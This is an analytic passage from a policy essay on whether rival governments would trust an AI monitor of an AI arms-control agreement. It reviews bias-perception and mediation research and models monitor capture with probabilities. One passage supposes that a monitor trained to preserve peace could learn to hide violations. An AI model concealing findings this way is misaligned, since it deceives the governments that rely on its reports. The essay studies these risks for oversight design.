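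Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side. This is discouraging for a monitor because specialists would be the first to read its findings. A Chinese engineer who knows a data centre well can think of many innocent explanations that are missing from the findings, and an American intelligence analyst can think of as many missing suspicious facts. However, the students rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highest were also the most emotionally involved, so the effect of knowledge is hard to separate from the effect of emotion.

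The experiment did not establish whether the coverage was fair, so one camp may have been partly right. Neutral students gave ratings closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but the better-informed neutral students gave ratings midway between the two camps'.

The effect also depends on how much people care. In a telephone survey of 160 voters three days before the 1980 US presidential election, two-thirds thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of the two main candidates, few of whom still had strong feelings about the campaign, to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. A routine report on chip inventories might therefore cause little trouble, while a rival state would read an accusation made during a crisis over Taiwan with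 much more hostility.

Later researchers have found the hostile media effect many times. Hansen and Kim's meta-analysis of 34 studies, *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* (2011), found a moderate average correlation of about 0.3 between taking a side and seeing bias against it. Gunther and Schmitt found a limit to the effect in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004). They gave opponents and supporters of genetically modified food the same text, presented as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. Both groups saw bias against their side in the article but not in the essay, perhaps because they expected a newspaper to influence many other people. If so, governments may react more calmly to a confidential finding than to a public one.

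Vallone and colleagues suggested that referees, mediators and arbitrators would face similar accusations, but they did not test this. A monitor addresses a narrower question than a television programme does, and its evidence can sometimes settle the matter. If it reports that a building contains 9,000 chips, both governments can send someone to count them. The effect is likely to be stronger for judgements that nobody can check so directly, such as whether a refused inspection was an attempt to hide something.

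### Proposals that come from an adversary

Rivals must first agree on a monitor, and people often like a proposal less when an adversary makes it. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues called this reactive devaluation. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses their best-known test, in which they described a plan for large American and Soviet cuts in nuclear weapons. Among Americans who were told that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80% when the plan was attributed to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

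*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when told it came from the other side.

The second study also found that, among Israeli Jews, hawks but not doves thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Similarly, if an American president negotiates an AI monitor with Beijing, the president's domestic opponents may distrust it because of who signed the deal.

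Devaluing a rival's proposal can be sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes, points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an enemy's support for it is useful information. If Beijing strongly prefers one of two monitors that look equally accurate, American officials have reason to ask whether Chinese engineers know something about it that American engineers don't.

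Fear of hidden information does not explain every case. In another of Ross's experiments, students imagined that a professor owed them something for their research and might offer either $900 or credit as a co-author. Students who were offered one rated the other as more valuable, even though they could not learn from the professor's choice how much either was worth to them.

A mediator can sometimes prevent the effect by making the proposal instead. Korobkin and Guthrie tested this in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement* (1994) with people who played injured plaintiffs. They were less likely to accept an offer from the defendant than the same offer from a mediator if the defendant had treated them badly, but the source made no such difference if the defendant had been polite. Rival states are closer to the plaintiffs who were treated badly, so they might be more likely to accept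 a design from a third party than one from Washington or Beijing, if both think the third party is independent.

There is less evidence for reactive devaluation than for the hostile media effect. Researchers usually cite the Soviet arms study from an unpublished manuscript, and reactive devaluation apparently lacks a comparable meta-analysis. Related work on domestic politics does support it. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen found that American students' support for a welfare plan depended more on which party backed it than on how generous it was.

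### Does a machine escape these effects?

A machine has no career to protect and no family in either country, so people may expect it to be less partisan than a human inspector. Some evidence suggests that this expectation reduces perceived bias. In *The Str(AI)ght Scoop* (2021), Cloudy, Banks and Bowman told some readers that an AI had written a news story. This encouraged them to see the author as objective and unemotional, and readers who did so saw less hostile bias. But these readers had no reason to suspect that a foreign government had built the AI, whereas a government dealing with a monitor would know who built it.

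Trust in algorithms varies with the task and with what people have seen. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person, in tasks that included guessing somebody's weight from a photograph. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. These professionals resemble a monitor's users much more closely than the other participants do.

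Mistakes can also reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a human. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts before they decided whether to bet on it or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the model's errors were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. An AI monitor might therefore lose more trust over each false alarm than human inspectors would, even if it raised fewer of them.

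In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Rival governments could not be allowed to adjust an AI's verdicts, since each would do so in its own favour. But they could have some control earlier, for instance by choosing part of the test data.

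People are less comfortable with a machine that judges them. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with 1,822 participants in total, who recognised that an algorithmic judge would be quick and cheap but trusted a human judge more, especially in emotionally difficult cases. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people also thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer. Giving people a hearing and a decision they could understand partly narrowed this gap.

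These participants compared the AI with a court in their own country, which most of them probably thought was reasonably impartial. A state accused by a rival may have no such court. If the alternative is a panel of the rival's officials, an AI could look better than it did in these experiments.

AI mediated well in at least one large study. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had an AI write statements intended to win the support of small groups in Britain who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and nobody had to accept an accusation. Still, rival governments may find it easier to accept an AI that drafts wording for both to consider than one that rules against either.

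In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for real construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. The parties must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft decision before issuing it. This setting is much easier than arms control because courts can enforce the result against either party.

The AI may itself react to who is speaking. Germani and Spitale, in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), asked four models how far they agreed with short texts on political and social subjects. Agreement fell when the researchers attributed the same text to a Chinese person, even in the Chinese model DeepSeek. If a monitor discounted Chinese officials' explanations in this way, Beijing would be right to suspect it of bias, but an outside observer could mistake Beijing's complaint for the hostile media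 effect.

### Country of origin

Much of the research on how a country's reputation affects trust in its products comes from marketing. In *The Animosity Model of Foreign Product Purchase* (1998), Klein, Ettenson and Morris surveyed 244 consumers in Nanjing, China, where Japanese troops had massacred civilians in 1937. People who were angrier with Japan were less willing to buy Japanese goods, whatever they thought of the goods' quality. Better accuracy scores might therefore not persuade a country to accept its rival's AI monitor, even if its experts believed the scores.

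In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The question was about governments as regulators, and the survey did not include China. The results give some reason to think that the public elsewhere would initially trust a European monitor more than an American or Chinese one, but they do not show that Chinese or American officials would accept it.

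An experiment on country of origin would have to show people the same AI system with the same record and change only its stated nationality. Such experiments with consumer chatbots would still provide little evidence about monitors, because a person who distrusts a foreign chatbot can simply close it.

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky is a more useful comparison. Like an AI monitor, antivirus software needs deep access to other people's computers and flags what looks suspicious. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, partly because Russian law could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. It moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and opened a centre in Zurich where governments could review its code. The United States still banned sales of its software to American customers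 in 2024.

For Washington, it was enough that Moscow could later pressure the company to change the code through an update, even if the existing code was not malicious. A Chinese government could reason the same way about an American monitor, even after inspecting every line of its code.

### Voice, procedure and result

If neither accuracy nor a change of nationality is enough, designers could try to win acceptance with a fair process. Researchers distinguish three things that people often call "being treated fairly". **Voice** is the chance to present one's case. **Fair procedure** also includes consistent rules, an unbiased decision-maker and reasons for the decision. A **favourable result** is getting what one wanted. A state could get some of these without the others. For example, a monitor that let China submit its own power readings, ignored them and then cleared it would give China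 voice and a favourable result but not a fair procedure.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether having a say makes a process seem fairer even when it can't change the result. They gave students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the process was the fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than did those who had no say.

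A hearing that cannot change the outcome may satisfy governments less than it satisfies individuals. One common explanation for why being heard makes a process seem fairer is that it shows people their group respects them. The United States and China do not belong to a group in that sense, though a government may care about being treated as an equal. Government lawyers would also notice if the monitor never changed a finding after hearing from the accused state.

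Fair procedure matters outside the laboratory too. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they had won. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 sets of data in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996) and found that fair procedures made the most difference when people received a bad result. This is encouraging because a monitor will have more difficulty convincing a state of its fairness after ruling against it than after clearing it.

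More recent work is less encouraging. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues ran a large series of experiments and found that a favourable result was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision. People who lost were also more likely to call the procedure unfair. This makes surveys like Tyler's harder to interpret, because a person who says "I accepted the decision because the process was fair" may think the process was fair because the decision favoured them.

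A fair process is worth having, but it is unlikely to persuade a government to accept a finding that could make it lose much of its AI industry. It is more likely to succeed when less is at stake, for instance if the finding leads only to another inspection.

Most citizens never deal with international organisations and learn about them from others. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg tested how messages about these organisations affected the confidence of almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If a government told its citizens that a monitor was biased, the monitor's own explanation would probably do little to change their minds.

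### From individuals to governments

Experiments on the public may predict officials' reactions fairly well. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). The two groups usually responded similarly, and political scientists had tended to exaggerate the differences. But none of this research tested how officials react to a rival's AI monitor, and governments don't decide by averaging their officials' opinions.

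Governments employ technical staff who can examine a system for months. In 2010 Britain set up a centre to inspect equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which ran the centre under the oversight of British security officials. In 2019 the oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, but British cyber security officials said they did not think the Chinese state had caused the flaws. These specialists distrusted the product's quality without assuming sabotage, which is more careful than the students' reaction to the news from Beirut.

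Their work did not settle what Britain would do. In 2020 the government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It said new American sanctions would force Huawei to change chip suppliers, which would make its products harder to check. Huawei's critics in Parliament had also been pressing for a ban. Technical evidence can inform a decision like this, but ministers also consider allies, voters and what might happen later.

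A government may also allege bias that it doesn't believe exists. Admitting a violation could bring sanctions and embarrass the leader at home, while blaming the monitor carries little risk. Vallone and colleagues similarly noted that partisans sometimes complain about the media just to get better treatment next time. Iran's accusations against the IAEA could have been sincere, tactical or both.

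Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a monitor is biased against a state it has just accused. If the state would complain 90% of the time when the monitor is biased and 60% of the time when it is fair, a complaint raises their estimate only to about 14%. If states complained about fair monitors just 10% of the time, a complaint would raise their estimate to 50%. Frequent tactical complaints therefore make it harder for a state with a real grievance to be believed. A complaint would be more convincing if the state also did something a cheat would avoid, such as immediately inviting third-country inspectors into the data centre.

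Conversely, a leader who wants a trade deal might praise a monitor that the country's own intelligence service distrusts. Public statements are poor evidence of what a government thinks, so researchers would have to ask officials privately.

### An experiment with officials

No known study has tested whether officials would trust an AI that monitors both their own country and a rival. The best participants for such a study would be American and Chinese officials who work on arms control, export controls or intelligence. Recently retired officials would be easier to recruit and could speak more freely.

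Each participant would read several invented case files about data centres, each with power readings, chip inventories and the accused state's reply. The researchers would randomly vary whether the accused state was the participant's own country or the rival, and whether the verdict came from human inspectors or an AI. They would also vary who had built the AI: the participant's country, the rival, both together or a third country. In some files, the accused state would have had a chance to question the evidence before the verdict.

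Some verdicts should be right and others wrong, because a good arrangement would lead officials to accept sound verdicts against their own country and reject unsound ones against the rival, not simply to trust more. The researchers could write the files themselves, so they would know which verdicts were sound, something Vallone and colleagues could not know about the news from Beirut.

Participants would say how likely the verdict was to be correct, whether the monitor favoured anyone, and whether they would advise their government to accept the verdict. To study insincere complaints, the researchers could tell half the participants that their answers would stay private and ask the other half to draft a statement for the rival delegation. If the drafts alleged much more bias than the private answers, many of the allegations would probably be tactical.

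The main obstacle is sample size. An experiment that showed each official one file would need nearly 400 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take only about 95 per group. Having each official judge several files would reduce the number needed, although one person's answers are not independent of each other.

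Even a successful experiment would leave out the pressure of a real accusation. Officials who calmly accept an invented verdict might react differently if accepting a real one meant shutting down their country's largest data centre. The researchers could recreate some of that pressure by running the exercise as a negotiation lasting several days, in which teams of officials must agree on a response and then defend it to people playing their president, their legislature and the press.

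## How does suspicion of bias undermine cooperation?

A government that suspects a monitor of serving its rival is less reassured by an all-clear, and even a small suspicion can make the all-clear useless. Using a neutral monitor may not solve this problem, because research on mediators suggests that neutrality does not guarantee credibility and that a biased source is sometimes easier to believe.

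### How much suspicion an all-clear can survive

Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is secretly breaking an AI agreement. An honest monitor would clear China 10% of the time if it were cheating and 98% of the time if it were complying. A monitor captured by China would always clear it. The officials will keep to the agreement only if they think the chance that China is cheating is at most 5%. All these numbers are illustrative assumptions.

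In 1,000 such situations, China would cheat in 200 and comply in 800. An honest monitor would clear China in 20 of the 200 cases of cheating and 784 of the 800 cases of compliance, so about 2.5% of the all-clears would be wrong. If there is a 30% chance that China has captured the monitor, the expected numbers of all-clears rise to 74 and about 789. About 8.6% of the all-clears would then be wrong, which is more than the officials will accept.

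If *k* is the probability of capture, the risk that remains after an all-clear is:

0.2(0.1 + 0.9*k*) / [0.2(0.1 + 0.9*k*) + 0.8(0.98 + 0.02*k*)]

This reaches 5% when *k* is about 12%. American officials could therefore be 88% sure that the monitor was honest and still find its all-clear useless. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this limit.

| Changed assumption | Risk after an all-clear if nobody suspects capture | Suspicion that makes the all-clear useless |
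|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 12% |
| Initial risk of cheating is 10% | 1.1% | 41% |
| Initial risk of cheating is 30% | 4.2% | 2% |
| Officials tolerate a 10% risk | 2.5% | 38% |
| Officials tolerate a 3% risk | 2.5% | 2% |
| Honest monitor clears only 1% of cheaters | 0.3% | 20% |

Making the monitor more accurate has a limited effect. Even if an honest monitor never made a mistake, a suspicion of about 21% that it was biased would be enough to make its all-clear useless. The initial distrust between the governments matters more than accuracy. If American officials start out more than 34% sure that China is cheating, the original monitor cannot reassure them even if they trust it completely.

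How much risk of cheating a government will tolerate depends on what it would lose if its rival cheated. With the earlier values of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing and 0 for being the only one to hold back, a government could accept a risk of up to one in three. A government that tolerates only a 5% risk would have to value being the only one to hold back at −17. Officials who think a lead in AI could decide the rivalry might well value it that low.

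The calculation also assumes that China is as likely to capture the monitor when it complies as when it cheats, but it has more reason to try when it cheats. Suppose the chance of capture is 30% if China is cheating and 5% if it is complying. The overall chance of capture is then only 10%, but the chance that China is cheating after an all-clear is still 8.6%. American officials therefore need to know how well the monitor would resist a government that had something to hide, not just whether it has a general reputation for honesty.

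More all-clears would not solve the problem. If the monitor is known to be honest and its mistakes are independent, a second all-clear lowers the risk from 2.5% to about 0.3%. If there is a 30% chance that the monitor has been captured, the second lowers the risk only from 8.6% to 7.3%, and a third hardly changes it, because a captured monitor would have issued all three.

Washington would still believe an accusation against China, since a monitor captured by China would never make one. The accusation would be right about 92% of the time, however much Washington had suspected capture. But other governments might suspect the United States instead. If they see a 30% chance that it controls the monitor and makes it accuse China every time, they should think the accusation only 43% likely to be right. They would then have good reason not to join sanctions, even if China had cheated.

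### From doubt to withdrawal

A government that expects unfair accusations, or thinks the monitor is passing its secrets to a rival, may withhold access, which makes the monitor less accurate. Suppose China closes some of its data-centre records, lowering the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 60% and raising its false-alarm rate from 2% to 6%. The risk of a violation after an all-clear rises to 9.6%, even if nobody suspects that the monitor has been captured. The share of accusations that are correct falls from 92% to 71%. Chinese officials would see more false accusations and might take them as proof that they had been right to restrict access.

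The refusal would also look suspicious. If a cheating state would refuse access 80% of the time and an honest but worried one 40% of the time, a refusal would raise the American estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to 33%. With the lower accuracy as well, even an all-clear from an honest monitor would leave that estimate at about 18%, close to the original 20%.

Instead of leaving the agreement at once, American officials could hedge by keeping a team and a large stock of chips ready to resume training. If this reduced the harm from Chinese cheating enough for them to tolerate a 10% risk, they could stay in the agreement and accept the original monitor's all-clears until their suspicion of bias reached 38%. But Chinese officials would see the preparations. If these raised their estimate of the chance of American cheating from 20% to 30%, a suspicion of bias of only 2% would make the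 monitor's all-clears about the United States useless to them, and they might leave the agreement themselves.

Suspicion does not always end in complete withdrawal. Iran's dispute with the IAEA went through several of these stages, but Iran still accepted a role for the agency in diluting its uranium.

In *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, Oestman and Wilson (2023) tested the effect of a biased monitor more directly. They divided 144 people at Rice University in Texas into two groups and had the groups compete for a prize by destroying each other's lottery tickets. Members of one group then chose how much money to send to members of the other. The computer tripled the money, and the recipient decided how much to return. Half the time, an "accident" destroyed some or all of the returned money, so a recipient who kept everything could hope the sender would blame bad luck.

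Some pairs had no monitor, some had a computerised monitor that truthfully reported whether an accident had happened, and some had one that they knew gave false reports half the time, always in the recipient's favour. People sent the most money with the honest monitor, and about equally little with the biased monitor and with no monitor. However, the difference between the honest and biased monitors was not statistically significant on the main test. That test also seems to have counted each sender's four decisions as if they came from four different people, which further weakens the evidence.

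Recipients returned significantly more under the biased monitor than with no monitor. Half its reports were still true, so recipients could not be sure that keeping the money would go unreported. A biased monitor may therefore slightly restrain the state it favours, even if it does not make the other state more trusting.

### The peacemaker nobody believes

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Leopoldo Galtieri that Britain would fight for the islands. Galtieri replied that Britain would not. Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing.

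Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator who favours neither side and only wants peace has the same problem. In his model, a government holds 60% of something valuable, such as a disputed territory, and does not know whether its opponent would fight for more. The mediator has information about this that is right 60% of the time. If the government believes the opponent is strong and will fight, it makes a larger concession, and war becomes less likely.

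With Kydd's illustrative values, a government will offer to keep 50% of the territory if it hears that its opponent is weak, but only about 42% if it hears that the opponent is strong. If the mediator's information suggests that the opponent is weak, telling the truth leads to a 20% chance of war, because the information may be wrong and the smaller concession may not satisfy a strong opponent. Lying reduces the chance to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore call the opponent strong whatever the information suggests, and a sensible government will ignore the warning.

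A mediator who also wants the government to keep its territory has a reason to tell it when the opponent is weak, so the government can believe the mediator's warnings that the opponent is strong. But a mild preference may not be enough. With the same values, and if war would hurt the mediator as much as the government, the mediator must care about the government's share at least 78% as much as the government does.

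Kydd's example of successful mediation is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in 1999 during NATO's bombing of Serbia. Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Milošević could believe the warning because Russia was on his side. Kydd acknowledges a competing account in which Russia no longer supported Milošević and the threat of invasion was unimportant. He adds that good mediators are rare because people who know one side well often come to share its preferences. Haig's long contact with the British helped him understand them but also made him useless to Argentina.

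### Vouching for a rival

Kydd reached almost the opposite conclusion about bias when he studied mistrust. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005, published in revised form in 2006) describes two parties that would both gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other will exploit it. The mediator knows something about how trustworthy each party is and can vouch for it. An AI monitor's role is closer to this, since giving a state the all-clear amounts to vouching for it.

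A monitor is credible to both states only if it ranks no cooperation above cooperation in which either state is exploited. For example, suppose a monitor scores a successful agreement at 1, no agreement at 0 and an agreement that one state secretly breaks at −3. If only China's honesty is in doubt, the monitor does best to clear China only when it is more than 75% sure that China is complying. A monitor that scored secret cheating at 0 would clear China whenever there was any chance of compliance, so its all-clears would not reassure the other state.

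A mediator that favours one party cannot build trust in both directions. If it favours the United States, it can honestly tell Washington whether to trust China, because it does not want China to exploit the United States. But it would encourage Beijing to trust the United States whether or not the United States was trustworthy, so Beijing would ignore it.

In Kydd's model, the prospect of future work can keep a slightly biased mediator honest. Clients dismiss a mediator who vouches for somebody who then cheats, so the mediator may lose more in future work than it gains by lying. This would be a weak safeguard for an AI monitor, because one hidden training run could matter more to the company that built it than any future contract. Kydd's mediator also never loses its job for a false warning. If governments replaced monitors only for missing violations, developers would have an incentive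 to build monitors that accuse too readily.

Other models differ on the effects of bias partly because they define it differently. In *Mediation and Peacekeeping in a Random Walk Model of Civil and Interstate War* (2003), Smith and Stam challenge the idea that bias helps, finding that biased mediators are not credible about which side is stronger. Kydd points out that their biased mediator does not care about the cost of war, whereas the one in his earlier model favours one side but also wants to avoid war. In both models, a mediator who cares only about peace is not credible. Kydd also discusses a model by Rauchhaus in which "neutral" mediators can be credible, but "neutral" here means preferring a compromise to either side's demands.

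### Can a mediator do as well as an arbitrator?

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, found that under certain conditions a mediator, who can only recommend a decision, can prevent war just as well as an arbitrator, who can enforce one. Their mediator meets each side privately, asks whether it is strong or weak, and recommends how to divide what they are fighting over.

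A mediator has difficulty persuading a strong side to accept half of a disputed territory, because that side could win more by fighting if its opponent is weak. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, and a strong side would win 80% of the rest against a weak opponent but half against a strong one. Fighting would then give it 64% of the original value against a weak opponent and 40% against a strong one, so it will accept half if it thinks its opponent has at most about a 42% chance of being weak. When a strong side faces a weak opponent, the mediator sometimes recommends an equal split and sometimes gives the strong side more. A strong side that is offered half therefore cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces, so it accepts.

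This works only if the mediator keeps what it hears secret and is prepared to quit when both sides say they are strong. Without that threat, a weak side would have more reason to claim to be strong. Real people may not behave as the theory predicts. In a laboratory test, players were more honest with a mediator than with each other but reached peace no more often, even when the mediator was a computer following the theory's best strategy.

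Fey and Ramsay argue that mediators who only pass on what they hear make no difference, and that a mediator needs an independent source of information to help. Their disagreement with Hörner and colleagues comes partly from what the parties are hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each side knows only its own cost of fighting. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, each side's strength also affects how well the other would do in a war, so it is more useful for the other side to learn about it.

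### What real mediations suggest

The historical evidence is also divided. Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) found that mediators in international conflicts did better when they knew more about the parties and when they were biased. Svensson's *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (2007) found that in civil wars, mediators who favoured the government made an agreement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels did not. His *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) found that biased mediators were more likely than neutral ones to produce agreements with safeguards such as power-sharing and outside security guarantees. He suggests that neutral mediators may hurry to reach an agreement, while biased ones make sure it protects their own side.

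Beber argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) that such comparisons can mislead because mediators do not enter conflicts at random. If biased mediators tend to join disputes that are easier to settle, they will look more effective than they are. After accounting for this selection, Beber found that impartial mediators did better. The objection is serious, but his adjustment also depends on assumptions about why mediators get involved.

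*Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee, 2013) offers one way to reconcile the findings. Lee found that success depended on a mediator's combined level of impartiality and interest in the conflict, rather than on either alone. A mediator who favours one side may make up for it by caring enough to put in time and money.

### From mediators to monitors

The historical results are the least useful for designing an AI monitor, because governments that mediate can offer aid, threaten sanctions or guarantee a settlement. A biased mediator may succeed by pressuring its ally rather than by giving credible information, and a monitor that only examines evidence cannot apply that pressure.

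The result about mediators who only want peace applies well to AI monitors that have to use their judgment. A monitor trained to prevent war or keep an agreement alive could learn to hide a violation if reporting it might cause a crisis, even though its goal sounds neutral. Training it to report accurately would give it less reason to deceive. The people who run an inspectorate could also have a reason to hide violations, since they lose their jobs if the agreement collapses.

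Neither of Kydd's models applies fully when the monitor can prove what it says. The mediators in his models cannot prove their claims, so the listener has to consider their motives. If both governments can check a finding themselves, as with a count of chips, the monitor's motives hardly matter. They still matter when the monitor chooses which evidence to leave out, or when secrecy prevents the governments from checking its conclusion.

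The comparison with arbitrators offers some hope for a monitor with no power to enforce its findings. But Hörner and colleagues assume an unbiased mediator with no private information, whereas a monitor is meant to gather its own. They acknowledge that some bias may be useful when a mediator has independent information. Their argument for secrecy applies more directly to what states declare to the monitor. A state may be more willing to admit a weakness, such as a shortage of working chips, if its rival will not hear about it. However, the rival then has less evidence to check the monitor's conclusions against.

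Kydd's trust-building model helps explain why mutual inspection can work without neutral monitors, because each side's monitor has good reason to tell its own government the truth about the rival.

### When opposite biases are better than a claim of neutrality

Governments can correct for a bias if they know its direction and rough size. Kydd describes an earlier model by Randall Calvert in which advice is especially informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. Two monitors with opposite biases could therefore settle some cases that a supposedly neutral monitor could not.

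Suppose an American-built monitor is known to be harsh on China. It clears China 2% of the time when China is cheating and 80% of the time when China is complying. A Chinese-built monitor, known to be lenient, accuses China 50% of the time when China is cheating and 0.1% of the time when it is complying. With the same 20% initial risk of cheating, an all-clear from the American monitor lowers the risk to 0.6%, and an accusation from the Chinese monitor is right about 99% of the time. Washington can believe the all-clear and Beijing can believe the accusation, because each comes from a monitor known to lean toward the opposite finding.

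The method leaves more cases undecided. If the monitors make mistakes independently, the American one will report a violation while the Chinese one reports none in about 20% of cases where China is complying and 49% of cases where it is cheating. When they disagree this way, the chance of a real violation is about 38%, which justifies another inspection but not sanctions.

Some real-world evidence supports using opposite biases. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of international organisations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004, found that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed disinterested. However, members who supply a government or a rebel group can also put pressure on it, so the organisations' success does not prove that the parties found them more credible.

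Opposite biases help only if the monitors sometimes report against their own side's interests. Washington would learn nothing from a Chinese monitor that always cleared China. The governments also need to measure these biases beforehand, for instance with name-swap tests, and again after every update. If the Chinese monitor secretly became harsher, Beijing would give its accusations too much weight. Balancing the monitors' political leanings also doesn't correct technical mistakes they share.

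An honest neutral monitor would be better than two openly biased ones if both governments trusted it, because it would settle more cases with fewer false alarms. But with two openly biased monitors, neither government has to believe a claim of neutrality that it cannot check.
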